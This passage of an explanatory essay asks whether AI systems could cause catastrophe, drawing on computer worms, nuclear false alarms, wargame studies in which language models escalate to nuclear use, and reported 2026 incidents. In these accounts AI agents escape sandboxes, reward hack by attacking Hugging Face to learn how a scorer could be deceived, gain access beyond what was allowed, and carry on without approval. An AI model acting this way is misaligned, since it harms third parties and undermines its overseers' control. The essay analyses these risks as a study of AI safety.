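| Mondelēz | Food | $188 million |

The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion, which *NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2022) attributes to the White House. The five companies in the table account for only about $2.1 billion. Many other victims never published a figure, so the total could easily be wrong by billions. Even the individual losses are uncertain, as Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

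Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, lost almost all its computers. Its ships could still sail, but staff at many of its port terminals could not tell which container belonged on which lorry. The company had about 150 servers that recorded who could use its network and how, and NotPetya wiped every one it could reach. The servers backed one another up, which protected against losing any one of them but not against losing all of them at once.

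The exception was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected a server before the attack. According to Smarter MSP, Maersk's staff had to bring the server's data back by plane. The company's chairman later said that employees had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while handling about 80 percent of the normal cargo volume by hand.

### Reach and speed without intelligence

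A program without general intelligence can reach a great many computers by copying itself. If every infected computer infects one more each hour, one infected computer becomes 8,192 (2¹³) after 13 hours. A skilled person breaking into one computer an hour would reach 13 in that time. The program only needs to be able to break into a typical computer, because each copy repeats the same attack.

The worms spread beyond the connections that people had given them. Morris argued in court that he had only exceeded his authorised access, because he had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The Second Circuit rejected this, partly because he had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account. In Sienicki and Sienicki's expression for effective power, the worm's access to resources, *r*, grew by a factor of thousands while its cognitive abilities, *c*, stayed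 close to zero.

This weakens the claim that a machine must be intelligent to obtain new connections, but Morris himself found the flaws the worm used and wrote the methods of attack into the program. Because the worm copied itself, he could apply his own intelligence thousands of times without being present. An intelligent system might also find the flaws itself.

A program that copies itself can also spread faster than people can respond. In 1988, sites first reported the Morris worm at 9 p.m., and by early the next morning it had infected thousands of computers. Programmers at Berkeley had worked out temporary defences by 5 a.m., too late to prevent most of the infections. Many sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, so they could not receive the instructions for these defences online. Most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release.

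NotPetya left even less time to respond. Craig Williams of the security company Cisco Talos told WIRED, as quoted by InsideHook, that it was the fastest-spreading malicious program his team had ever seen, and that "by the second you saw it, your data center was already gone". That was a fair description of its spread inside a company's network, but an earlier worm, Slammer, had spread faster across the public internet. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) found that the number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The whole program was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph.

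Slammer spread too fast for anyone to intervene once it had started. Administrators could have stopped it only by fixing the flaw it used or setting up automatic barriers beforehand.

### The limits of a fixed program

A fixed program can't devise a new method when defenders block the old one. Once administrators had changed the weak passwords and repaired the flaws that the Morris worm used, it couldn't get back in. An agent that adapts to obstacles, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, could look for another way in.

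This limit protects people only if they block the old method. More than a month after the Morris worm, several suppliers had reportedly still not provided fixes for the software flaws. Months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a fix for the main flaw the malware used, but many companies had not installed it. NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers, so one computer without the fix could endanger updated ones on the same network.

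People can also adapt a program that cannot learn. In July 2001, somebody corrected a mistake in a worm called Code Red and released a new version, which infected about 359,000 computers in less than a day. A worm with an active author is therefore more dangerous than its fixed rules alone would make it, although the author has to notice a problem and write something new before the worm can change.

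Variety among computers also limits how far a worm can spread. The Morris worm could run on only two families of machines, so most of the internet was immune. But variety may not protect the people who use a vulnerable product. In March 2004 the Witty worm infected 12,000 computers in half an hour, although only customers of one security company were vulnerable and their computers were scattered across the internet.

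Maersk's recovery shows that a company can rebuild even after a destructive worm. The recovery depended partly on luck, since the server in Ghana survived only because of a power cut. Without that server, Maersk would probably have needed much longer, but it still had its ships, cranes and staff, and could buy new computers from suppliers that NotPetya had not hit.

### What a threat to civilisation would require

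A worm could threaten civilisation only if it disabled essential services in many countries at once and people could not restore them for a long time. Whether it could disable so many at once depends heavily on shared infrastructure. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten power companies each have a 1 in 100 chance of losing their control computers in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten use the same software, and any attack that defeats one defeats the others, the chance is 1 in 100.

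Companies do share software on this scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. The update spread through CrowdStrike's distribution system rather than by copying itself. Most organisations recovered within days or weeks because the update had not destroyed their data or equipment.

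A longer breakdown would probably require physical damage. When hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. They could not have done so if the attack had destroyed the large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged machinery at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, but its makers needed detailed knowledge of that plant. The makers of a fixed program that attacked power stations everywhere would have to learn about many different designs in advance.

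The worm would also have to prevent recovery. It might stay hidden until it had corrupted the backups, or disable the communications and electricity that repair crews need. An outage lasting months across several continents could kill a very large number of people through lack of clean water, food and medicine. But most buildings, farmland and tools would survive, along with many people who knew how to use them, so a permanent collapse seems less likely than after a large nuclear war.

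A worm could cause such a war if it reached the right computers. The Morris worm reached some sites on Milnet, an unclassified military network, but not classified systems, which GAO says were physically separate from the internet. A worm that crossed that kind of barrier could corrupt the data that officers use to judge whether an attack is under way, as a 46-cent chip did in 1980. It could start a war this way without understanding nuclear strategy or being able to launch a missile.

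## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

None of the machines in the earlier cases could detect that its output made no sense. NORAD's computers reported a faulty chip's random digits as Soviet missiles, and MCAS acted on a sensor reading of 75 degrees that any pilot would have found absurd. A more intelligent machine might catch such errors, which would make intelligence a safeguard. One way to examine this is to ask whether such a machine would have been safer in Stanislav Petrov's post at the Soviet warning centre than he was.

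The obvious candidates for judging an alarm are *language models*, programs like those behind ChatGPT that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions and reason in writing. The public evidence comes from invented crises, not real warning centres. In these crises, models play national leaders or advise them, which is a much broader job than judging one alarm.

### The case for better judgement

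A capable model could have followed Petrov's reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. It could also have checked the alarm against the ground radars, the position of the Sun and the record of earlier faults within seconds, and it would not have been tired or afraid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mainly warns against racing to build machines more intelligent than people. But it accepts that such machines might suffer less from the cognitive limits and emotions that distort human decisions, so that fewer conflicts would begin with a misperception.

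Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how much better judgement could achieve:

chance that the attack is real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the chance, before the alarm sounds, of an attack that night, s is the chance that the satellites would report five missiles if an attack had begun, and f is the chance that they would do so if nobody had launched any. Using invented numbers, let s be 1 in 10, because a real attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles, and let f be 1 in 1,000. On a quiet night, with p at 1 in a million, the chance that the alarm is real is about 1 in 10,000. In a grave crisis, with p at 1 in 100, that chance is about 50 percent. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) report in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that Petrov also put the odds at 50/50.

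A perfect reasoner with the same information might therefore have been as unsure as he was. Its estimate would also have depended on the value of f its designers gave it. If they had said such errors occur once in a million nights, it would have put the chance of a real attack at 9 percent on the quiet night and 99.9 percent in the crisis. The designers had not foreseen sunlight on clouds, so they might well have supplied a figure that low. Intelligence helps if the machine doubts the figure or finds other evidence, but in 1983 there were only a few minutes to look.

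### Payne's 21 games

The most widely reported experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

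On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 verbal descriptions of actions, eight of which were concessions or withdrawals. The others ranged from diplomatic protest through conventional war, nuclear threats and a tactical nuclear strike (a limited strike on a military target) to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

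Each option had a value between −95 and 1,000, which the program did not show the models. The side that chose the option with the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear threat or anything more severe, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising the action by one to three steps, and it reported the accident only to that model.

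| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the tactical level | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In 16 games (76 percent), at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities.

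Newspapers drew more from the 95 percent figure than it supports. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes a headline that the models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and calls it accurate, but Payne tested no humans. The figure is also a share of games, not decisions. The two sides made about 658 choices, and Payne's appendix counts 28 at the tactical level or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also chosen that level or above on the last turn of every game, those choices would be only about 11 percent of the total.

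The 95 percent may also include some games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne counted every game that reached a tactical strike or any option he ranked above it, and two of those higher options are only threats.

A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the published totals also mix the models' choices with the program's random accidents, which occurred 46 times across 18 of the 21 games. Full nuclear war occurred in three games, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and several tactical strikes, and an accident raised each choice to full nuclear war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these two wars as GPT-5.2's choices.

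The objection weakens the general finding less. An accident could raise an action by at most three steps, and a tactical strike is three steps below a threat to destroy cities. So in at least 16 games, at least one model deliberately chose a tactical strike or a higher-ranked option.

### How the models reasoned

The models' written reasoning was often shrewd. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which built trust. It then went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more severe moves. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. GPT-5.2 avoided escalation when it had no deadline and lost every such game against another model. With a deadline, it reached the tactical level every time, reasoning in one game that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

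In one of Payne's scenarios, which resembles Petrov's situation, both leaders received a warning that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Claude began one such game by ordering its forces back to their pre-crisis positions. It noted that its information had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it was trying to prevent. In another game with the same warning, Gemini launched a full nuclear attack on the fourth turn, arguing that the opponent's repeated threats masked its final preparations. Both arguments were coherent, so a commander judging them by the quality of their prose would have had trouble choosing between them.

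The models handled accidents worse. Payne's program told a model when its own action had escalated by accident and prompted it to consider saying so, but no model ever told its opponent. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. They had little evidence that these were accidents, but Petrov's post required him to consider that a threatening signal might be an error.

Earlier models had behaved similarly, with much poorer reasoning. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, copies of a single model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Stanford HAI's summary, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that every model escalated in ways that were hard to predict and that some used nuclear weapons. The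 worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for one nuclear attack.

By 2026 the models could track an opponent's reputation over many turns and explain their moves in the terms nuclear strategists use. They had become much better at strategy, but not obviously more restrained. The two experiments differ too much to directly compare how often each generation used nuclear weapons.

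### Whether the games measure the models or the rules

Payne's scoring rule rewarded escalation. A side that chose a milder action than its opponent lost territory, and a threat against cities gained little until either side had reached the tactical level. The score did not include civilian deaths. The scenarios also encouraged escalation, since every one described weakness or delay as very damaging. One included the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and another mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered".

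Payne replies that the same instructions produced very different behaviour in different models, and that each model kept its style whichever country it led. This shows that the wording did not determine everything, but it could still have had a large effect. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline, which suggests that such details matter a great deal. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

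In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a different result from a game that let AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The players found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and did so again after one side received extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson caution that this result is only suggestive, because they ran each version just a few times. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation more to the text from which models learn, which contains far more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis.

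The models may also be role-playing. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was framed as a move in an academic game about an imaginary resource. Only one country in this game had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game. Some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although the language should not affect such a decision.

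*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, does not use a game. It asked eight models to advise a country in short scenarios written by specialists. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were to take no forceful action, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of answers, almost always the threat to use nuclear force. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of answers.

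Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical nuclear level in every one of Payne's games with deadlines, but hardly ever recommended nuclear use as an adviser in Jensen's study. Much of this difference is probably due to the game, which added a running score, an opponent and a clock.

Jensen and colleagues also tested the consistency of the advice by asking every question five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers were not purely random, since independent draws with a 15 percent chance of a nuclear option would produce such a mixture on 56 percent of the questions. An officer who asked only once would see a single confident answer and would not know that the next might be the opposite.

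The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. This increased the rate by up to 8 percentage points and did not lower it significantly for any model.

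Few studies compare models with people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave models the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China that they had given to teams of national-security experts. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether they had to simulate a discussion among the players or just state a decision. The simulated players hardly interacted, so they largely lacked the objections that can make a human team useful. The crisis included no nuclear options, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. These experiments therefore do not yet show whether models would use nuclear weapons more readily than people in the same position.

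### Strategic skill and restraint

A model can be good at finding actions that achieve a goal without having the restraint to reject some of them even when they would work. In Payne's games, Claude predicted its opponents' moves most accurately and also reached the tactical nuclear level most often. Jensen and colleagues found that a Gemini model gave the steadiest advice on escalation. It was the model most likely to recommend no escalation, but also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons.

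If the aim is to gain territory before a deadline, and escalating gains territory, better reasoning will tend to lead to escalation. This is the main difficulty with relying on intelligence as a safeguard. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which people reward the answers they prefer, gave GPT-5.2 a reluctance to escalate that enough pressure could overcome, but he cannot prove this without access to the company's records. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 lost every match against another model because of that reluctance, so an organisation that chose its adviser by these results would have rejected the most restrained candidate.

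A real leader wants the country to survive, and an intelligent adviser that understood the consequences of nuclear war would count them as a loss for both sides. Payne's scoring did not, so his games do not refute the idea that good judgement makes a mistaken war less likely. They show that a model uses its judgement to pursue whatever aim people give it, including a badly specified one, as in Wiener's bottle factory.

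Petrov's job was to decide whether a warning was real, which did not require trying to win, and a model given only that task might do well. Rendall and colleagues still list reasons for caution. AI abilities develop unevenly, so a system that reasons well in general may miss something a person would grasp at once. An adversary may also find inputs that manipulate the system, as researchers have repeatedly done with leading models. The adversary could then choose which errors it makes, unlike the random errors caused by the faulty chip in 1980.

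The danger also depends on what the model is allowed to do with its conclusion. A model that can only raise doubts about an alarm could, at worst, lead officers to dismiss a real attack, while one that can also confirm an alarm could help start a war over a false one. For any country whose forces could still retaliate after being hit, the same model is a much smaller risk in the first role, even though it is equally intelligent in both.

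### Trust in a system that seems competent

Even a model that judged warnings better than Petrov could increase the danger if people stopped checking it. Podvig warned of this automation bias, in which people may act on a mistaken recommendation or miss a problem because the machine has not reported one. Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* lists it and complacency among the mental failings that decision aids can trigger. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement.

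Automation bias can contribute to fatal decisions made within a minute. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border classified a returning British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

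In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report the largest experiment on automation bias in military decisions, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, then could reconsider their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence, and whether the adviser, human or AI, was described as highly competent also mattered.

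*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with people at the United States Military Academy and presents the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group was less susceptible to this bias and judged more accurately when to trust AI. This is encouraging for armed forces that train their officers well, but most of the participants were not soldiers, nobody's life depended on their answers, and an experiment cannot reproduce the situation of an officer who believes missiles are on their way.

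Training individual officers does not settle who decides to install the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that senior commanders may adopt a flawed system for an entire organisation, in which case an operator who follows it is obeying orders, not showing bias. Apparent competence probably has its greatest effect at this level. A program that writes like an experienced analyst could plausibly be chosen to advise a president, though nobody would choose a light sensor for that role, and each good answer makes it easier to justify giving the program more to do. Dennett's warning about clueless machines applies less obviously here, because the machine may really be better than people at most of the job.

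In tests by Jensen and colleagues, good performance on one nuclear question did not reliably predict good performance on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

A model can also gain influence without having authority over weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that language models used for analysis can amplify other information that shapes nuclear decisions. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends using them to explore how a war might escalate, but insists that people decide on any launch. Most nuclear-armed states have made similar promises, but the person making the final decision could still accept the model's analysis every time.

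NORAD's false alarms give an estimate of 2.7 wrong triggers a year. If officers fail to stop one in 100, the yearly risk of a wrong launch is about 2.6 percent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intelligent system cuts the wrong triggers to a tenth, or 0.27 a year, but the officers come to trust it and fail to stop one in five. The expected number of wrong launches is then 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054 a year, which makes the yearly risk about 5 percent, roughly double what it was before.

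A machine that makes a tenth as many mistakes reduces the risk only if people become less than ten times as likely to let a mistake through. Commanders could estimate that likelihood by adding wrong recommendations to exercises and counting how many officers object. They would have to keep the exercise data out of the live system, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.

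## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The language models in Payne's games could launch only imaginary missiles, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into real computers at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI had set up barriers to keep them off the internet. The attack therefore directly tests the objection that an intelligent system can obtain connections nobody gave it.

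On 26 August, OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published a report. OpenAI's technical report covers what the agents broke into and how the company responded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly examines why they did it. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their text. Because they had far more material than they could read, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the attack, to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They warn that its summaries may have been too favourable to the agents.

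### The test and its barriers

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, each agent could use only one specified flaw, and any other route would count as a failure.

Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a computing environment separated from OpenAI's other systems. The agent had a command line and programming tools, and could install extra software packages from an internal store. OpenAI did not intend it to reach the internet or communicate with other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

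Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be broken with the specified flaw. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

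### What the agents reached

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages through the package store, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sells a version of that model to the public.

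| | Access OpenAI intended | Access the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| Their own sandboxes | Use of the tools inside | Control of the machine underneath, in some cases |
| Other agents | None | A shared message board |
| The internet | None | Public websites, from 8 July |
| OpenAI's research systems | Installing software packages | Administrator control of the package store and, by 19 July, of a wider group of computers |
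| Hugging Face | None | Code running on 41 data-processing workers, administrator-level access to a group of computers, private data and four private code repositories |
| Other companies | None | A customer's sandbox on the cloud service Modal, and a user's account at a company OpenAI does not name |

The agents got into Hugging Face by combining passwords and keys that people had accidentally left on the public internet with flaws in the company's software. Once they could run code on one worker, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrative access to several groups of computers.

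The agents also got past a repair. In late June, agents in an earlier run had taken over the package store, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By just after midnight on 8 July, new agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. The Morris worm could not have done this because its methods were fixed.

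The agents' numbers also helped them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. One agent will almost certainly fail, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,200 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. If the agents can exchange messages, one that succeeds can tell all the others how to get out, whereas isolated agents would each have to find a way themselves. Real agents' attempts are less independent, since copies of one model tend to try the same things, but the example shows why an unplanned connection between agents can matter as much as any single agent's ability.

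### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face explained the attack as an attempt to cheat. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its conclusion that the agents had guessed that the company might host ExploitGym's solutions. OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions online, and calls this *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

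METR agrees that the agents were cheating, but found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They already had their answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag.

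METR looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the agents into these categories, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused an agent's behaviour.

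About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to get round a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. The agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed. In Leveson's terms, their process model was wrong, as those of MCAS and the pilots had been. Their skill at finding security flaws did not prevent this mistake and made its consequences much worse.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent joined the attack. Among the few that held back, one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account because it would mean manipulating a real person. Only three to six agents considered alerting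 a human, and none did.

### The harm and how it stopped

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reports that the attackers accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered its public models and data or the software it distributes. It repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement.

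OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down, but does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the relevant alarm only on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and staff linked this to Hugging Face the next day. They then shut down the tests, and on 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model.

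AI also helped the defenders. A system that used language models to sort security alerts first flagged the intrusion to Hugging Face, and other models helped staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The leading commercial models refused this work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a model it could run on its own computers.

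People at OpenAI had chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, staff following up an automatic alert found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call team said there was no need to stop the run. After the crash on 4 July, investigators found that somebody or something had taken over the store, but the managers responsible for such incidents did not understand what the messages meant.

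This failure differed from the one Wiener feared, in which a machine finishes before anyone can react. The break-in took hours, but the first alert came two weeks before it. The staff had time, information and the power to stop the run, which is more than the officers in Perimeter's bunker would have had, but they had no reason to think that agents leaving notes for one another were dangerous. OpenAI says its new monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what to look for.

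### What people had already given them

The attack refutes the simplest version of the connection view, in which people alone decide what a machine can reach. It also counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better technical design cannot free a system from outside limits, because the agents got past their permissions. But the institutions and physical resources around them still limited them, since Hugging Face could revoke their credentials and OpenAI could turn off the computers they ran on.

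OpenAI had also given the agents powerful computers, hacking tools and, in many cases, days to work. At the time of the earlier break-in, it had given many of its research programs the same password to the package store. The store could fetch software from the internet, so there was already a route out, guarded only by imperfect software. Strangers had left working credentials where anyone could find them. The adviser in the locked room has none of these things, so the attack is little evidence of whether it could get out.

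A simple tool with the same password and the same route out of the sandbox would not have used either. The agents needed both their ability to solve problems and a flawed boundary to gain access to another company. Better barriers could have prevented this attack, but their designers would have had to find the flaws before the agents did.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into surrounding systems while taking ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI's customers use could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. If the result holds, models can be made much less likely to attack without being made less intelligent.

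### Real targets within reach of a test

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

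In Anthropic's incidents, people had set up the tests wrongly and left real organisations within reach. Staff at NORAD made a similar mistake in November 1979, when they believed a test was more separate from the real world than it was. The connection view fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, because people accidentally supplied the connection. But a simple tool with the same access could not have broken into organisations that nobody had programmed it to attack.

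A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) falls between the two. The institute compared seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. It deliberately gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI's account, the institute had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but had not told them how they could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulation while looking for a way in. This was a problem of delegated authority, because no technical barrier failed and the agent used a connection meant for downloading tools for another purpose.

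Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have sometimes broken out of their restrictions rather than only using access that was left open. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described other incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

### Ability and willingness

In September 2026, the institute published a comparison that seems to show the danger growing with intelligence. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an early version of its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. It was looking for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked the models for such an attack, and the targets were outside their task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra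 ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent.

Astra's rate is 4.6 times as high, but a completed attack requires both willingness and skill:

chance of a completed attack = chance of attempting one × chance that an attempt succeeds

With invented figures for the missing terms, very different explanations fit the results.

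| | Astra attempts | Astra's attempts succeed | Sol attempts | Sol's attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only skill differs | 40% | 73% | 40% | 16% |
| Only willingness differs | 36.5% | 80% | 7.9% | 80% |

Sol may be as willing to attack as Astra but less skilled, so it usually fails. Astra may instead have become more willing to attack without becoming more skilled, in which case reducing its skill would not address the cause. The two may also differ in both skill and willingness.

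There is good evidence that Astra is more skilled at hacking than Sol. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard hacking challenges, although it still failed most of the medium and hard ones. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that Sol had missed.

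The evidence about Astra's disposition is mixed. OpenAI's safety overview says that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites outside tests, described in OpenAI's own documentation, in which Astra created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and carried on without receiving approval, which skill alone cannot explain. Astra may be more careful than Sol in office tasks and less careful when its task is hacking, in which case neither set of tests shows how it tends to behave in general.

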